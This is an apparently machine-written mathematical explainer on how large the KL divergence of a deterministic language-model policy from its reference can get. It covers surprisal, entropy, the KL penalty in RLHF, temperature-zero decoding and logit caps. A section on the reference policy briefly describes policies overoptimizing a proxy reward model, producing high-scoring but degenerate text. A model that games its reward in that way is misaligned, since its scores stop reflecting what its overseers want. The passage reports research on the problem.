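# Maximum KL divergence of a deterministic policy from a language-model reference

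## Policies, reference models, surprisal and KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers of language models use it during reward training, when an algorithm adjusts a model so that its answers earn higher scores, to measure how far the model has moved from the one they started with. A deterministic policy is the extreme case, a model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt. How large the divergence can get in that case depends on how the starting model spreads probability over text.

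### The probability of a whole output

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks taken from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained on human judgments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A sampling program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It stops when it draws a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a length limit. The complete token sequence, including the end-of-sequence token if there is one, is an output.

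A model used this way defines a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, and the field calls that distribution a policy, a word it took from reinforcement learning. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the term in this sense and writes the policy as π. If $x$ is the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ the output, the probability of the output is a product of next-token probabilities:

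$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

This is the autoregressive factorization. It involves no approximation, since any distribution over sequences splits up in this way.

The last factor is the probability of the end-of-sequence token given everything before it, which Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026) write separately in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*. Without it, the product gives the probability that an output *begins* with certain tokens, which is larger than the probability that it consists of those tokens and then stops. An output that reaches the length limit has no such factor, because the program cuts it off regardless of what the model would have generated next. In their experiments on writing style, Ziegler and colleagues had the policy always generate exactly 24 tokens, so the end-of-sequence token played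 no part.

The length limit in these definitions makes the set of possible outputs finite. An ordinary language model is not guaranteed to ever produce the end-of-sequence token, which is why *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) proposes a changed final layer.

An output here is a sequence of tokens. Several token sequences can spell the same sentence, so the sentence's probability is the sum of theirs. The definitions below apply to token sequences because reward training computes probabilities on token sequences.

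### From logits to probabilities

The next-token probabilities come from the last step of the model's computation. For each token $v$ in the vocabulary the network produces a score $z_v$, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive and the division makes them add up to 1. Only differences between logits matter: adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing.

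Many programs divide the logits by a temperature before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits, which shifts probability toward the likelier tokens. Ziegler and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for their style tasks and treated the sharpened model as their starting point. The reference distribution therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the network's weights.

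### Surprisal

Probabilities of long outputs are tiny, and products of them are awkward to work with. Logarithms turn the products into sums. The surprisal of an output is the negative natural logarithm of its probability:

$$s(y) = -\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The subscript marks the reference policy, the fixed model with which other policies are compared. The term "surprisal" is common in psycholinguistics, where surprisal theory holds that a word takes more effort to process when it is less predictable from the preceding context. Here, surprisal only measures how improbable an output is. It is 0 for an output with probability 1 and grows without bound as the probability approaches 0.

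Surprisal calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. An output with one more nat of surprisal is about 2.72 times less probable. One nat equals about 1.44 bits, the unit used with base-2 logarithms.

A toy reference model shows how surprisals add up. Suppose its vocabulary consists of "yes", "no" and the end-of-sequence token, and its outputs are at most two tokens long. The logits below are invented.

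| Position | Token | Logit | Probability | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | 2 | 0.665 | 0.41 |
| First | no | 1 | 0.245 | 1.41 |
| First | end of sequence | 0 | 0.090 | 2.41 |
| Second, after "no" | yes | 0 | 0.045 | 3.09 |
| Second, after "no" | no | 0 | 0.045 | 3.09 |
| Second, after "no" | end of sequence | 3 | 0.909 | 0.09 |

The output "no" followed by the end-of-sequence token has probability 0.245 × 0.909, or about 0.223, so its surprisal is the negative log of 0.223, which is 1.50 nats. Adding the two token surprisals, 1.41 + 0.09, gives the same result. Nearly all of the surprisal comes from the first token, because this reference usually stops after "no". The output "no yes", which the length limit cuts off, has surprisal 1.41 + 3.09 = 4.50 nats and a probability of about 0.011.

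The table also shows that lowering the temperature makes a rare token more surprising, even though the network is the same. When the temperature drops from 1 to 0.7, the probability of the end-of-sequence token in first position falls from 0.090 to 0.044, and its surprisal rises from 2.41 to 3.12 nats.

Lambert's example training code applies a log-softmax to the model's logits, selects the log-probabilities of the tokens that were generated, and sums them over the sequence. The negative of that sum, computed with the reference model, is the surprisal of the output.

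### Entropy and support

Surprisal belongs to a single output. Entropy describes a whole policy, and measures how widely it spreads its probability:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

A policy that splits its probability evenly between two outputs has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. An 80/20 split gives about 0.50 nats. A deterministic policy has an entropy of 0 because it puts all its probability on one output.

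Entropy can also refer to the next token alone, at one point in the text. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from the entropy over outputs, which is the sum of the next-token entropies along an output, averaged over the outputs that the policy produces. They also warn that low entropy means a model's outputs are predictable, but not necessarily correct.

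The support of a policy is the set of outputs that it gives nonzero probability. For a deterministic policy, the support is one output per prompt. For a plain softmax model, it contains every token sequence within the length limit, including gibberish, because the exponential of a logit is never zero in exact arithmetic.

### KL divergence and its direction

The KL divergence of a policy π from the reference is

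$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence of π from the reference is the average log-ratio of an output's probability under π to its probability under the reference. The average is taken over outputs drawn from π. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

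Suppose the reference model answers a prompt "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2, and after training the model gives each answer half the time. The "yes" term of the KL divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8), about −0.24, and the "no" term is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2), about 0.46, for a total of 0.22 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.19 nats. Because the order matters, KL divergence isn't a distance in the mathematical sense, although papers on reward training often call it one.

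Because the average runs over the policy's own outputs, an output that the policy never gives adds nothing to the total, however common it is in the reference. An output that the policy gives often and the reference hardly ever gives adds a lot. Sources name this direction differently, so the formula is safer than either name. Lambert calls KL(π‖π_ref) the reverse KL, while Mao and colleagues call it the forward KL.

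*Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) defines KL divergence for distributions with common support, meaning that both give positive probability to the same outputs. Taken literally, this rules out comparing a deterministic policy with an ordinary language model. The usual convention in information theory also covers distributions with different supports. A term counts as zero when π(y) = 0, and as infinite when π(y) is positive but π_ref(y) = 0.

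A paper may report the KL divergence between next-token distributions at a single position, the average per token, or the divergence over whole outputs. The divergence over whole outputs equals the sum of the next-token divergences along an output, averaged over outputs drawn from π, so for long outputs it can be hundreds of times larger than the per-token average. Below, KL means the value for whole outputs on one prompt. Experiments usually average this value over many prompts.

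### What the reference policy is for

In reward training, the reference is usually a frozen copy of the model from before training began. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. The reference is needed because the reward model is reliable, at best, only on the kind of text it learned from. A policy optimized far enough against these scores will produce outputs that score well but read badly. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that readers can follow but that ends in a badly wrong answer.

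Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The policy trains on

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and β sets the price of moving away. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the second term is β times the KL divergence. They gave it three jobs. It rewards variety, as an entropy bonus would; it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid; and in the style tasks, where labelers judged only style, it kept the text coherent and on topic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)*, a textbook, describes how implementations commonly spread the penalty out: each token carries its own difference of log-probabilities, while the reward score arrives once, at the end. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still use a KL penalty of this sort.

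Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL values, which made the runs hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and adjusted β during training, raising it when the KL was above the target and lowering it when the KL was below. One target was 8 nats. At that value the policy's outputs are, in geometric mean, about 3,000 times more probable under the policy than under the reference. Spread over 24 tokens, 8 nats is a third of a nat per token.

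The same experiments also used KL as a measurement. Ziegler and colleagues plotted reward against KL and found that policies allowed a larger KL earned more reward but produced less natural text. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made such graphs their main subject in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its score as the true, or gold, reward. They then trained smaller reward models on labels from the large one and optimized policies against the smaller models' scores, the proxy reward. As KL from the initial policy grew, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Most of their reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so KL was used only to measure how far the policy had moved from the initial one.

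KL divergence is an imperfect measure of how much a policy has been optimized. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Even with n at 60,000, it reached only about 10 nats, while reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL for comparable improvements. A policy can drift from the reference in ways unrelated to the reward, and that drift still counts toward the KL. They concluded that KL gives clean trends within one optimization method but shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

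Later work treats KL as a budget. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ask how large that budget should be, given the number of human comparisons used to build the proxy. In their model, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the budget exceeds roughly that logarithm, more KL doesn't increase the achievable gain, and the policy risks over-optimizing against the proxy.

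These graphs and budgets measure KL from zero, where the policy and the reference agree, but they don't establish its maximum. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that when one output scores highest, the optimal policy without a penalty produces only that output. If training does drive a model to one output for each prompt, its KL from the reference equals the surprisal of that output. How large the KL can get, and whether it can be infinite, therefore depends on how improbable the reference can make an output.

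## Why the KL of a single-output policy is that output's surprisal

Take one prompt $x$ and a policy that always gives the same output $y$. Mathematicians call such a distribution a point mass and write it $\delta_y$. Assume that the reference gives $y$ some positive probability, however small. The KL divergence of $\delta_y$ from the reference is a sum with one term for every possible output. For any output $y'$ other than $y$, the term is $0 \cdot \log(0/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x))$, which the usual convention sets to 0, because $p \log p$ shrinks to 0 as $p$ does and any other value would make the KL jump when an output's probability reached exactly zero. Only the term for $y$ itself remains:

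$$\mathrm{KL}(\delta_y \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = 1 \cdot \log \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = -\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The right-hand side is the surprisal of $y$. It does not depend on the reward or the training algorithm, so any two policies that always output $y$ have the same KL from the reference. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \delta_y)$, is infinite if the reference gives any other output positive probability.

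Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, prove this identity for a narrower reference distribution, which is the model's own with the wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up to total 1. They train models on mathematics problems that come with a worked solution, and they ask how far that solution lies from the correct answers the model would produce by itself. If the model answers correctly with probability $p$, the scaling divides the solution's probability by $p$. The KL is then the solution's surprisal under the full model plus $\log p$, which is never more than the surprisal because $\log p$ is negative or zero. In one of their small examples, the worked solution has probability 0.08 and all correct answers together have 0.29, so restricting the reference to correct answers lowers the KL from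 2.53 nats to 1.29.

### The same result token by token

Training code handles one token at a time, and the identity also holds at that level. It follows from the chain rule for KL divergence, which *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) states and proves as a lemma. If two distributions each describe a pair of things, the KL between them is the KL for the first thing plus the average KL for the second thing given the first. Applying the rule once per token gives the sum of next-token divergences mentioned earlier:

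$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\big],$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$, and positions after the end of an output count as zero.

A deterministic policy has only one possible prefix at each position, so there is no need to average over prefixes. Its next-token distribution is a point mass on $y_t$, whose KL from the reference is $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. These terms sum to the surprisal of the whole output, by the autoregressive factorization. With the toy reference from the previous section, a policy that always outputs "no" and stops has a KL of 1.50 nats, and one that always outputs "no yes" has a KL of 4.50 nats.

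Contexts that the policy never reaches add nothing to the sum. If a policy always opens with "no", its probabilities for what follows "yes" don't affect its KL.

The chain rule also explains why the KL of a deterministic policy takes so little compute to calculate. For an ordinary policy, the term at position $t$ is an average over every possible prefix, and the number of prefixes grows exponentially with $t$. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024), which expands the KL in the opposite direction, samples one output and sums the next-token divergences along it, which in general gives only an approximation. A deterministic policy has only one output, so a single pass of the reference model over that output gives the exact KL.

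Each token adds a surprisal of zero or more, so the total can't fall as the output gets longer. A deterministic policy's KL is therefore at least the surprisal of its opening tokens, however predictable the rest of the output is.

### Averaging over prompts

Write $y(x)$ for the output that a deterministic policy gives to prompt $x$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, define the KL over many prompts as the average of the KLs on single prompts, with the prompts weighted by how often they occur. For a deterministic policy this becomes

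$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y(x) \mid x)\big].$$

The average KL over prompts can be far from the KL on any single prompt. If the policy's output has a surprisal of 2 nats on half the prompts and 100 nats on the other half, the average is 51 nats. Large differences are likely when a policy has collapsed to one reply for every prompt. Under the reference, "I don't know" is a fairly probable answer to an obscure question but a very improbable response to a request for a poem, so the KL is much higher for the poem request.

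The average KL also depends on the prompts, so two experiments with different prompts can yield different KLs for the same pair of models.

### The KL ceiling

Splitting the logarithm in the definition of KL gives a formula for any policy, deterministic or not:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \underbrace{\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, s(y)}_{\text{average surprisal}} - \underbrace{H(\pi)}_{\text{entropy}}.$$

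The first part is the average surprisal, under the reference, of the outputs that the policy gives. The second is the policy's own entropy.

The KL ceiling follows in two steps. An average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it, so the average surprisal is at most the surprisal of the reference's least likely output. Entropy is never negative, so subtracting it can only lower the result. Hence, for every policy,

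$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \max_{y} s(y) = -\log \min_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Only a policy that always gives the same least likely output reaches this bound, because reaching it requires both maximum average surprisal and zero entropy. If two outputs tie for least likely, a policy that gives each half the time has an entropy of log 2, so its KL is about 0.69 nats below the bound. The proof requires a least likely output, which exists because the length limit keeps the set of outputs finite. Over many prompts, the maximum average KL is the average of the maximum KLs for the individual prompts.

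For a given average surprisal, a policy with lower entropy has a higher KL, but the difference is usually small. A policy that spreads its probability over $k$ outputs has an entropy of at most $\log k$, so with a thousand outputs its KL is at most 6.9 nats below their average surprisal. A policy can therefore have a very large KL without collapsing to a single output, as long as its outputs are improbable under the reference.

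### From the likeliest output to the least likely

Suppose the reference has four possible outputs, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.05. The table shows the formula applied to several policies, with all values in nats.

| Policy | Average surprisal | Entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always B | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Always C | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Always D | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
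| C or D, half the time each | 2.30 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| All four equally often | 1.67 | 1.39 | 0.28 |
| The reference itself | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0 |

The first four policies are all deterministic, so their entropy is zero, but their KLs range from 0.69 to 3.00 because the KL depends on which output the policy always gives. The lowest value is the surprisal of the reference's most likely output, called the min-entropy. It can be close to zero. For example, if the reference already gives one answer 99 percent of the time, a policy that always gives that answer has a KL of about 0.01 nats.

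Whether a policy is deterministic also can't be inferred from its KL. A policy that alternates between C and D has the same KL as one that always gives C.

The reference's entropy, 1.16 nats here, is also the average KL of a policy fixed to repeat a single output drawn from the reference. Half the time the draw produces A and the policy's KL is 0.69 nats; one time in twenty it produces D and the KL is 3.00 nats. A policy that made a fresh draw every time would be the reference itself, with a KL of 0. The average surprisal is the same in both cases, so the difference in KL comes entirely from the fixed policy's loss of variety.

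The min-entropy is at most the entropy, which is at most the ceiling. All three are equal only when the reference gives every output the same probability, and each then equals the log of the number of outputs. Otherwise, the least likely output has a below-average probability, so the ceiling is higher than that log. For a reference with four outputs and a ceiling of 3.00 nats, the log is 1.39 nats, less than half the ceiling.

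Beirami and colleagues call a reference δ-bound if no output has a probability above δ. They use this property to study best-of-n sampling, but it also implies that every deterministic policy has a KL of at least log(1/δ). If the reference's likeliest answer to a prompt has a probability of one in a million, a policy that always gives that answer has a KL of 13.8 nats, and no deterministic policy has a lower one. When a prompt calls for a long answer, even the likeliest answer can be very improbable, so a deterministic policy can have a large KL while producing ordinary text.

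### Policies that are almost deterministic

A softmax with finite logits never gives a token a probability of exactly 1. If a policy with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives its favored token a logit 20 higher than every other token's at each step, the other tokens have a combined probability of about 0.0001 per step. Over 1,000 tokens, the policy then has about a 10 percent chance of straying from its favored output. With a gap of 30, that chance falls to about one in 200,000.

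The KL still approaches the surprisal smoothly as a policy approaches determinism. Shin, Chang and Ye (2026) derive such a limit in *LEGO-OPD*, a method for training models that handle both images and text. They multiply a language model's next-token probabilities by $e^{\alpha r(v)}$ and rescale them, where $r(v)$ scores how well token $v$ fits an image and α sets the strength of the adjustment. As α grows, the KL from the original distribution rises steadily toward the negative log of the total probability that the original gave to the top-scoring tokens, but doesn't reach it at any finite α. Their proof uses the fact that KL is continuous, even where an adjusted probability falls to zero, if there are finitely many tokens and the original distribution gives each a positive probability.

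The same algebra applies to whole outputs. In the four-output example, give D a score of 1 and the others 0. The KL is 2.31 nats at α = 5 and 2.99 at α = 10, and it approaches 3.00 as α grows. If C and D both score 1, the limit is 1.39 nats, because the policy still produces both, with C four times as often as D, as in the reference.

Another near-deterministic policy gives $y$ most of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ it gives $y$, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it draws an output from the reference. Wang and colleagues prove that the KL of a mixture equals the average KL of its components minus the mutual information between the choice of component and the output. Mutual information measures how much the output reveals about which component produced it, and it can't exceed the entropy of the choice. Here the components have KLs of $s(y)$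 and 0, so

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,s(y) - h(\varepsilon) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; (1-\varepsilon)\,s(y),$$

where $h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log(1-\varepsilon)$ is the binary entropy, the entropy of a choice between two options. When $y$ is very improbable under the reference, the output reveals the component almost perfectly, and the KL sits at the lower end of the range. With a surprisal of 50 nats and ε = 0.01, the first term is 49.5 and the binary entropy is 0.06, for a KL of 49.4. Since the binary entropy never exceeds 0.69 nats, most of the loss comes from the factor $1-\varepsilon$: a policy that lapses into the reference's behavior one time in a hundred loses about one percent of its KL.

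Lapses lower the KL here because the policy produces ordinary text when it lapses. If it instead gave a second fixed output with a surprisal of 80 nats, its KL would be 50.2 nats, slightly more than the surprisal of its main output. The only upper limit on the KL of a nearly deterministic policy is the ceiling.

A lapse can also start partway through an output, and its effect then depends on how surprising the part it replaces was. Wang and colleagues give the model the beginning of a worked solution, let it write the rest, and keep the result if it is correct. Otherwise they use the worked solution. In the example where always giving the worked solution has a KL of 1.29 nats, letting the model write from scratch lowers the KL to 0.57, but giving it the first token lowers the KL only to 1.17. That token accounts for most of the solution's surprisal, so varying the rest makes little difference.

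The KL of best-of-n sampling can be calculated exactly in an example from Beirami and colleagues, where the reference has two equally likely outputs and the reward prefers one of them. Best-of-n returns the other output only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability $2^{-n}$. Both outputs have a surprisal of log 2, so the average surprisal is log 2 under any policy, and the KL is $\log 2 - h(2^{-n})$, where h is the binary entropy. This is 0.131 nats for n = 2 and 0.685 for n = 10, just under the maximum of 0.693. Many papers calculate the KL of best-of-n as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 1.40 for n = 10, about twice the maximum for any policy with this reference. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound on the KL.

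### Decoding at temperature zero

The usual way to get a fixed output from a language model is to set the temperature to 0, so that the program always picks the token with the highest logit. In exact arithmetic, and as long as no two tokens tie, this makes any model, including the reference, a deterministic policy. The reference decoded at temperature 0 has a positive KL from the same model sampled at temperature 1, although their weights are identical.

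Temperature-zero decoding picks the most likely token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most likely output. Suppose the first token is "the" with probability 0.6 or "a" with probability 0.4, and that "the" has two equally likely continuations while "a" has only one. Temperature-zero decoding starts with "the" and produces an output with probability 0.3, or 1.20 nats of surprisal. The output starting with "a" has probability 0.4, or 0.92 nats. The KL of temperature-zero decoding can therefore exceed the reference's min-entropy.

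Real systems are less deterministic than this description implies. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different completions of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common appeared 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of the 1,000 runs continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

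The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process several users' requests together in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. When the batch size changes, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic can add numbers in a different order. This can shift the logits slightly and change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, after which the texts diverge.

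Thinking Machines rewrote these routines so that they added numbers in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. This slowed generation. In a test with a smaller model, the best version of the new code took 42 seconds for a job that the standard software finished in 26.

Such variation changes the KL little when outputs are long. The KL of the policy the server actually ran is the average surprisal of its outputs minus their entropy. With 80 distinct completions, the entropy is at most log 80, or 4.4 nats, and because no completion accounted for more than 7.8 percent of the runs, it is at least 2.6 nats. If the average surprisal were 300 nats, subtracting the entropy would lower the KL by about one percent.

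## How vocabulary, softmax and length limit the surprisal

A token's surprisal can exceed log V, the log of the number of tokens in the vocabulary, although log V is commonly used as a shortcut for the maximum. Log V is the surprisal of each token under a uniform reference, which gives every token probability 1/V. For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, it is 10.8 nats. Any other reference gives some tokens more than 1/V, so it has to give others less, and those tokens have a surprisal above log V. In the toy reference with three tokens, log 3 is 1.10 nats, but "yes" after "no" has a surprisal of 3.09 nats.

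The maximum entropy of the reference's next-token distribution is log V, where V is the vocabulary size. This entropy is the average surprisal of tokens drawn from the reference. A policy under reward training picks its own tokens, and it can pick ones that the reference would almost never draw, so log V does not bound their surprisal.

A confident reference makes unlikely tokens especially expensive. If its favorite token has probability $p$, the other V − 1 tokens share what is left, and the least likely of them gets at most an equal share. The surprisal of that token is therefore at least

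$$\log(V-1) + \log\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

In every context, the least likely token has a surprisal of at least log V, which is 12.45 nats for a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.99, this minimum rises to 17.1 nats, and if it has a probability of 0.9999, to 21.7 nats.

### The token floor

Token surprisal has an upper limit only if something limits the logits. Suppose that every logit lies between −B and B. A token's probability is smallest when its own logit is −B and all the others are B:

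$$\eta = \frac{e^{-B}}{e^{-B} + (V-1)e^{B}} = \frac{1}{1+(V-1)e^{2B}}.$$

This is a token floor, a probability below which no token can fall in any context. The surprisal of a token is then at most

$$\log\frac{1}{\eta} = \log\big(1+(V-1)e^{2B}\big) \approx 2B + \log V.$$

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the same formula holds for logits in any interval of width R, with R replacing 2B.

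Some models have such an interval built in. In *Gemma 2* (2024), the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind describes a family of open models that pass each final logit $z$ through the function

$$z \leftarrow 30 \tanh(z/30).$$

The function hardly changes small logits but shrinks large ones. A logit of 10 becomes 9.6, a logit of 30 becomes 22.8, and a logit of 60 becomes 28.9. The output always stays between −30 and 30. This "soft cap" is meant to keep training stable, but it also puts a floor on each token's probability.

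The vocabulary has 256,128 tokens, which matches the smallest model's 590,118,912 embedding parameters divided by its width of 2,304. With B = 30, the bound is 60 + 12.45 = 72.45 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³².

The cap still allows a policy to be almost deterministic. A policy trained from Gemma 2 has the same cap, so the logit of its most likely token can exceed the others by at most 60. At that gap, all the other tokens together have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²¹ per step.

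Temperature changes the floor, because dividing the capped logits by a temperature also divides the width of their interval. At a temperature of 0.7, which Ziegler and colleagues used for their style tasks, the width grows from 60 to 85.7 and the bound rises to 98.2 nats. At a temperature of 2, the bound drops to 42.5 nats.

Other models use different caps. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model for mathematical reasoning whose final logits pass through the function

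$$\tilde{z} = 23\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{z+5}{7.5}\right),$$

where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The capped logits lie between 0 and 23, so the bound on token surprisal is about 23 + log V. The function is not symmetric: a raw logit of 0 becomes 15.2, which leaves about twice as much room below it as above.

The final logit cap varies among later Gemma models. Gemma 4 configurations set it to 30, as in Gemma 2. A 34-layer configuration of Gemma 3 turns it off, while another configuration built on the Gemma 3 architecture sets it to 30. Calculating the floor therefore requires the `final_logit_softcapping` value from the exact reference model's configuration file.

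### Why a capped model stays below its bound

The surprisal of any token splits into two parts:

$$s(v) = s(v_{\text{top}}) + (z_{\text{top}} - z_v).$$

The first part is the surprisal of the reference's most likely token, and the second is the gap between the two logits. A logit cap of 30 limits the gap to 60. The surprisal of the most likely token is at most log V, which it reaches only when all tokens are equally likely. For a token to reach 72.45 nats, the reference would have to put that token's logit at the bottom of the range and leave the other 256,127 tied at the top, which would make its distribution almost uniform.

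Language models are trained to make the actual next token likely, so their predictions on ordinary text are far from uniform. In *Gemma 2*, test models with 200 million to one billion parameters, trained from scratch, had perplexities between 17 and 23. Perplexity is the exponential of the average token surprisal, so these models averaged about 3 nats per token, against 12.45 for a uniform guess. When a capped reference gives its most likely token a probability of 0.9, that token has a surprisal of 0.1 nats, and no other token's surprisal can exceed 60.1 nats.

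When the reference is confident, even a surprisal near 60 nats requires extreme logits at both ends of the range. To get capped logits of 29 for one token and −29 for another, the network has to produce raw logits of about 61 and −61.

Whether unlikely tokens ever lie that far down is unclear. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) examines the logits in order from highest to lowest and finds that, near the top, they fall in a straight line against the log of their rank:

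$$z_{(r)} \approx \mu - \alpha \log r.$$

Here $r$ is the rank, μ the height of the line and α its slope. For Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, the line fits the 2,000 highest logits closely, and after normalization the curves from 1,000 contexts in ten books nearly coincide. Softmax turns such a line into a power law, so the token of rank $r$ has probability proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$. If the line continued through a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens with an illustrative slope of 2, the last token would have a surprisal of 25.4 nats.

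The line may not continue that far. The same study rebuilds whole next-token distributions from the exact top logits and a straight line for the rest, then measures the divergence from the true distribution. This is a weak test of the lowest logits because tokens with almost no probability contribute almost nothing to the divergence, so a reconstruction could be wrong by 20 nats about the least likely token and still have a low divergence.

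Statistics that developers log during training also don't show the lowest logit. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) tests whether the choice of optimizer, the rule that updates the weights, can keep final logits from growing. It trains models of Gemma 3 1B's design with and without the final cap, and records three statistics of the logits on validation text: the root mean square of the raw logits, the root mean square after subtracting their mean, and the largest log-sum-exp, which is the log of the sum in the softmax denominator.

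A token's surprisal is the log-sum-exp minus the token's logit, so the log-sum-exp alone does not determine it. The root mean square of the logits averages over the whole vocabulary, so it can be small even when one logit is extreme. With 256,128 tokens and a root mean square of 3 around the mean, one logit could in principle lie 1,518 below the mean.

Anyone with the weights can find the lowest token probability in one context by running the model once. This produces every logit, and the token with the smallest logit is the least likely. Finding the maximum surprisal over all contexts is infeasible because there are far too many to try.

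### Models without a cap

Without a cap, the logits still have a limit that depends on the weights. The last layer of the network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. Each token $v$ has its own output vector $w_v$ of the same length, and its logit is the dot product $w_v \cdot h$. The gap between the logits of two tokens is

$$z_u - z_v = (w_u - w_v)\cdot h \;\le\; \|w_u - w_v\|\,\|h\|,$$

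where the bars denote the Euclidean length of a vector. This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: a dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths. If no output vector is longer than $W$ and no hidden state longer than $\rho$, no gap exceeds $2W\rho$, and the surprisal of a token is at most about $2W\rho + \log V$.

The weights give $W$ directly. The limit on $h$ comes from normalization, which rescales the hidden state just before the dot products. Gemma 2 uses RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor, the gain. After the division, a vector with $d$ entries has length $\sqrt{d}$, so its length after the gain is at most $\sqrt{d}$ times the largest gain.

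Suppose a model has a width of 2,304, as in the smallest Gemma 2 model, with gains all equal to 1 and output vectors of length 1. The hidden state then has length 48, the largest possible gap is 96, and the bound on token surprisal is 108.5 nats. The gains and output vector lengths here are invented, and a real model's bound can be lower or much higher, since the largest possible gap grows in proportion to the length of the output vectors.

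The bound with $\|w_u - w_v\|$ is never looser than the one with $2W\rho$ and can be much tighter. Adding the same vector to every output vector can make $W$ arbitrarily large, but it doesn't change the differences between output vectors, or the probabilities, since all logits shift equally.

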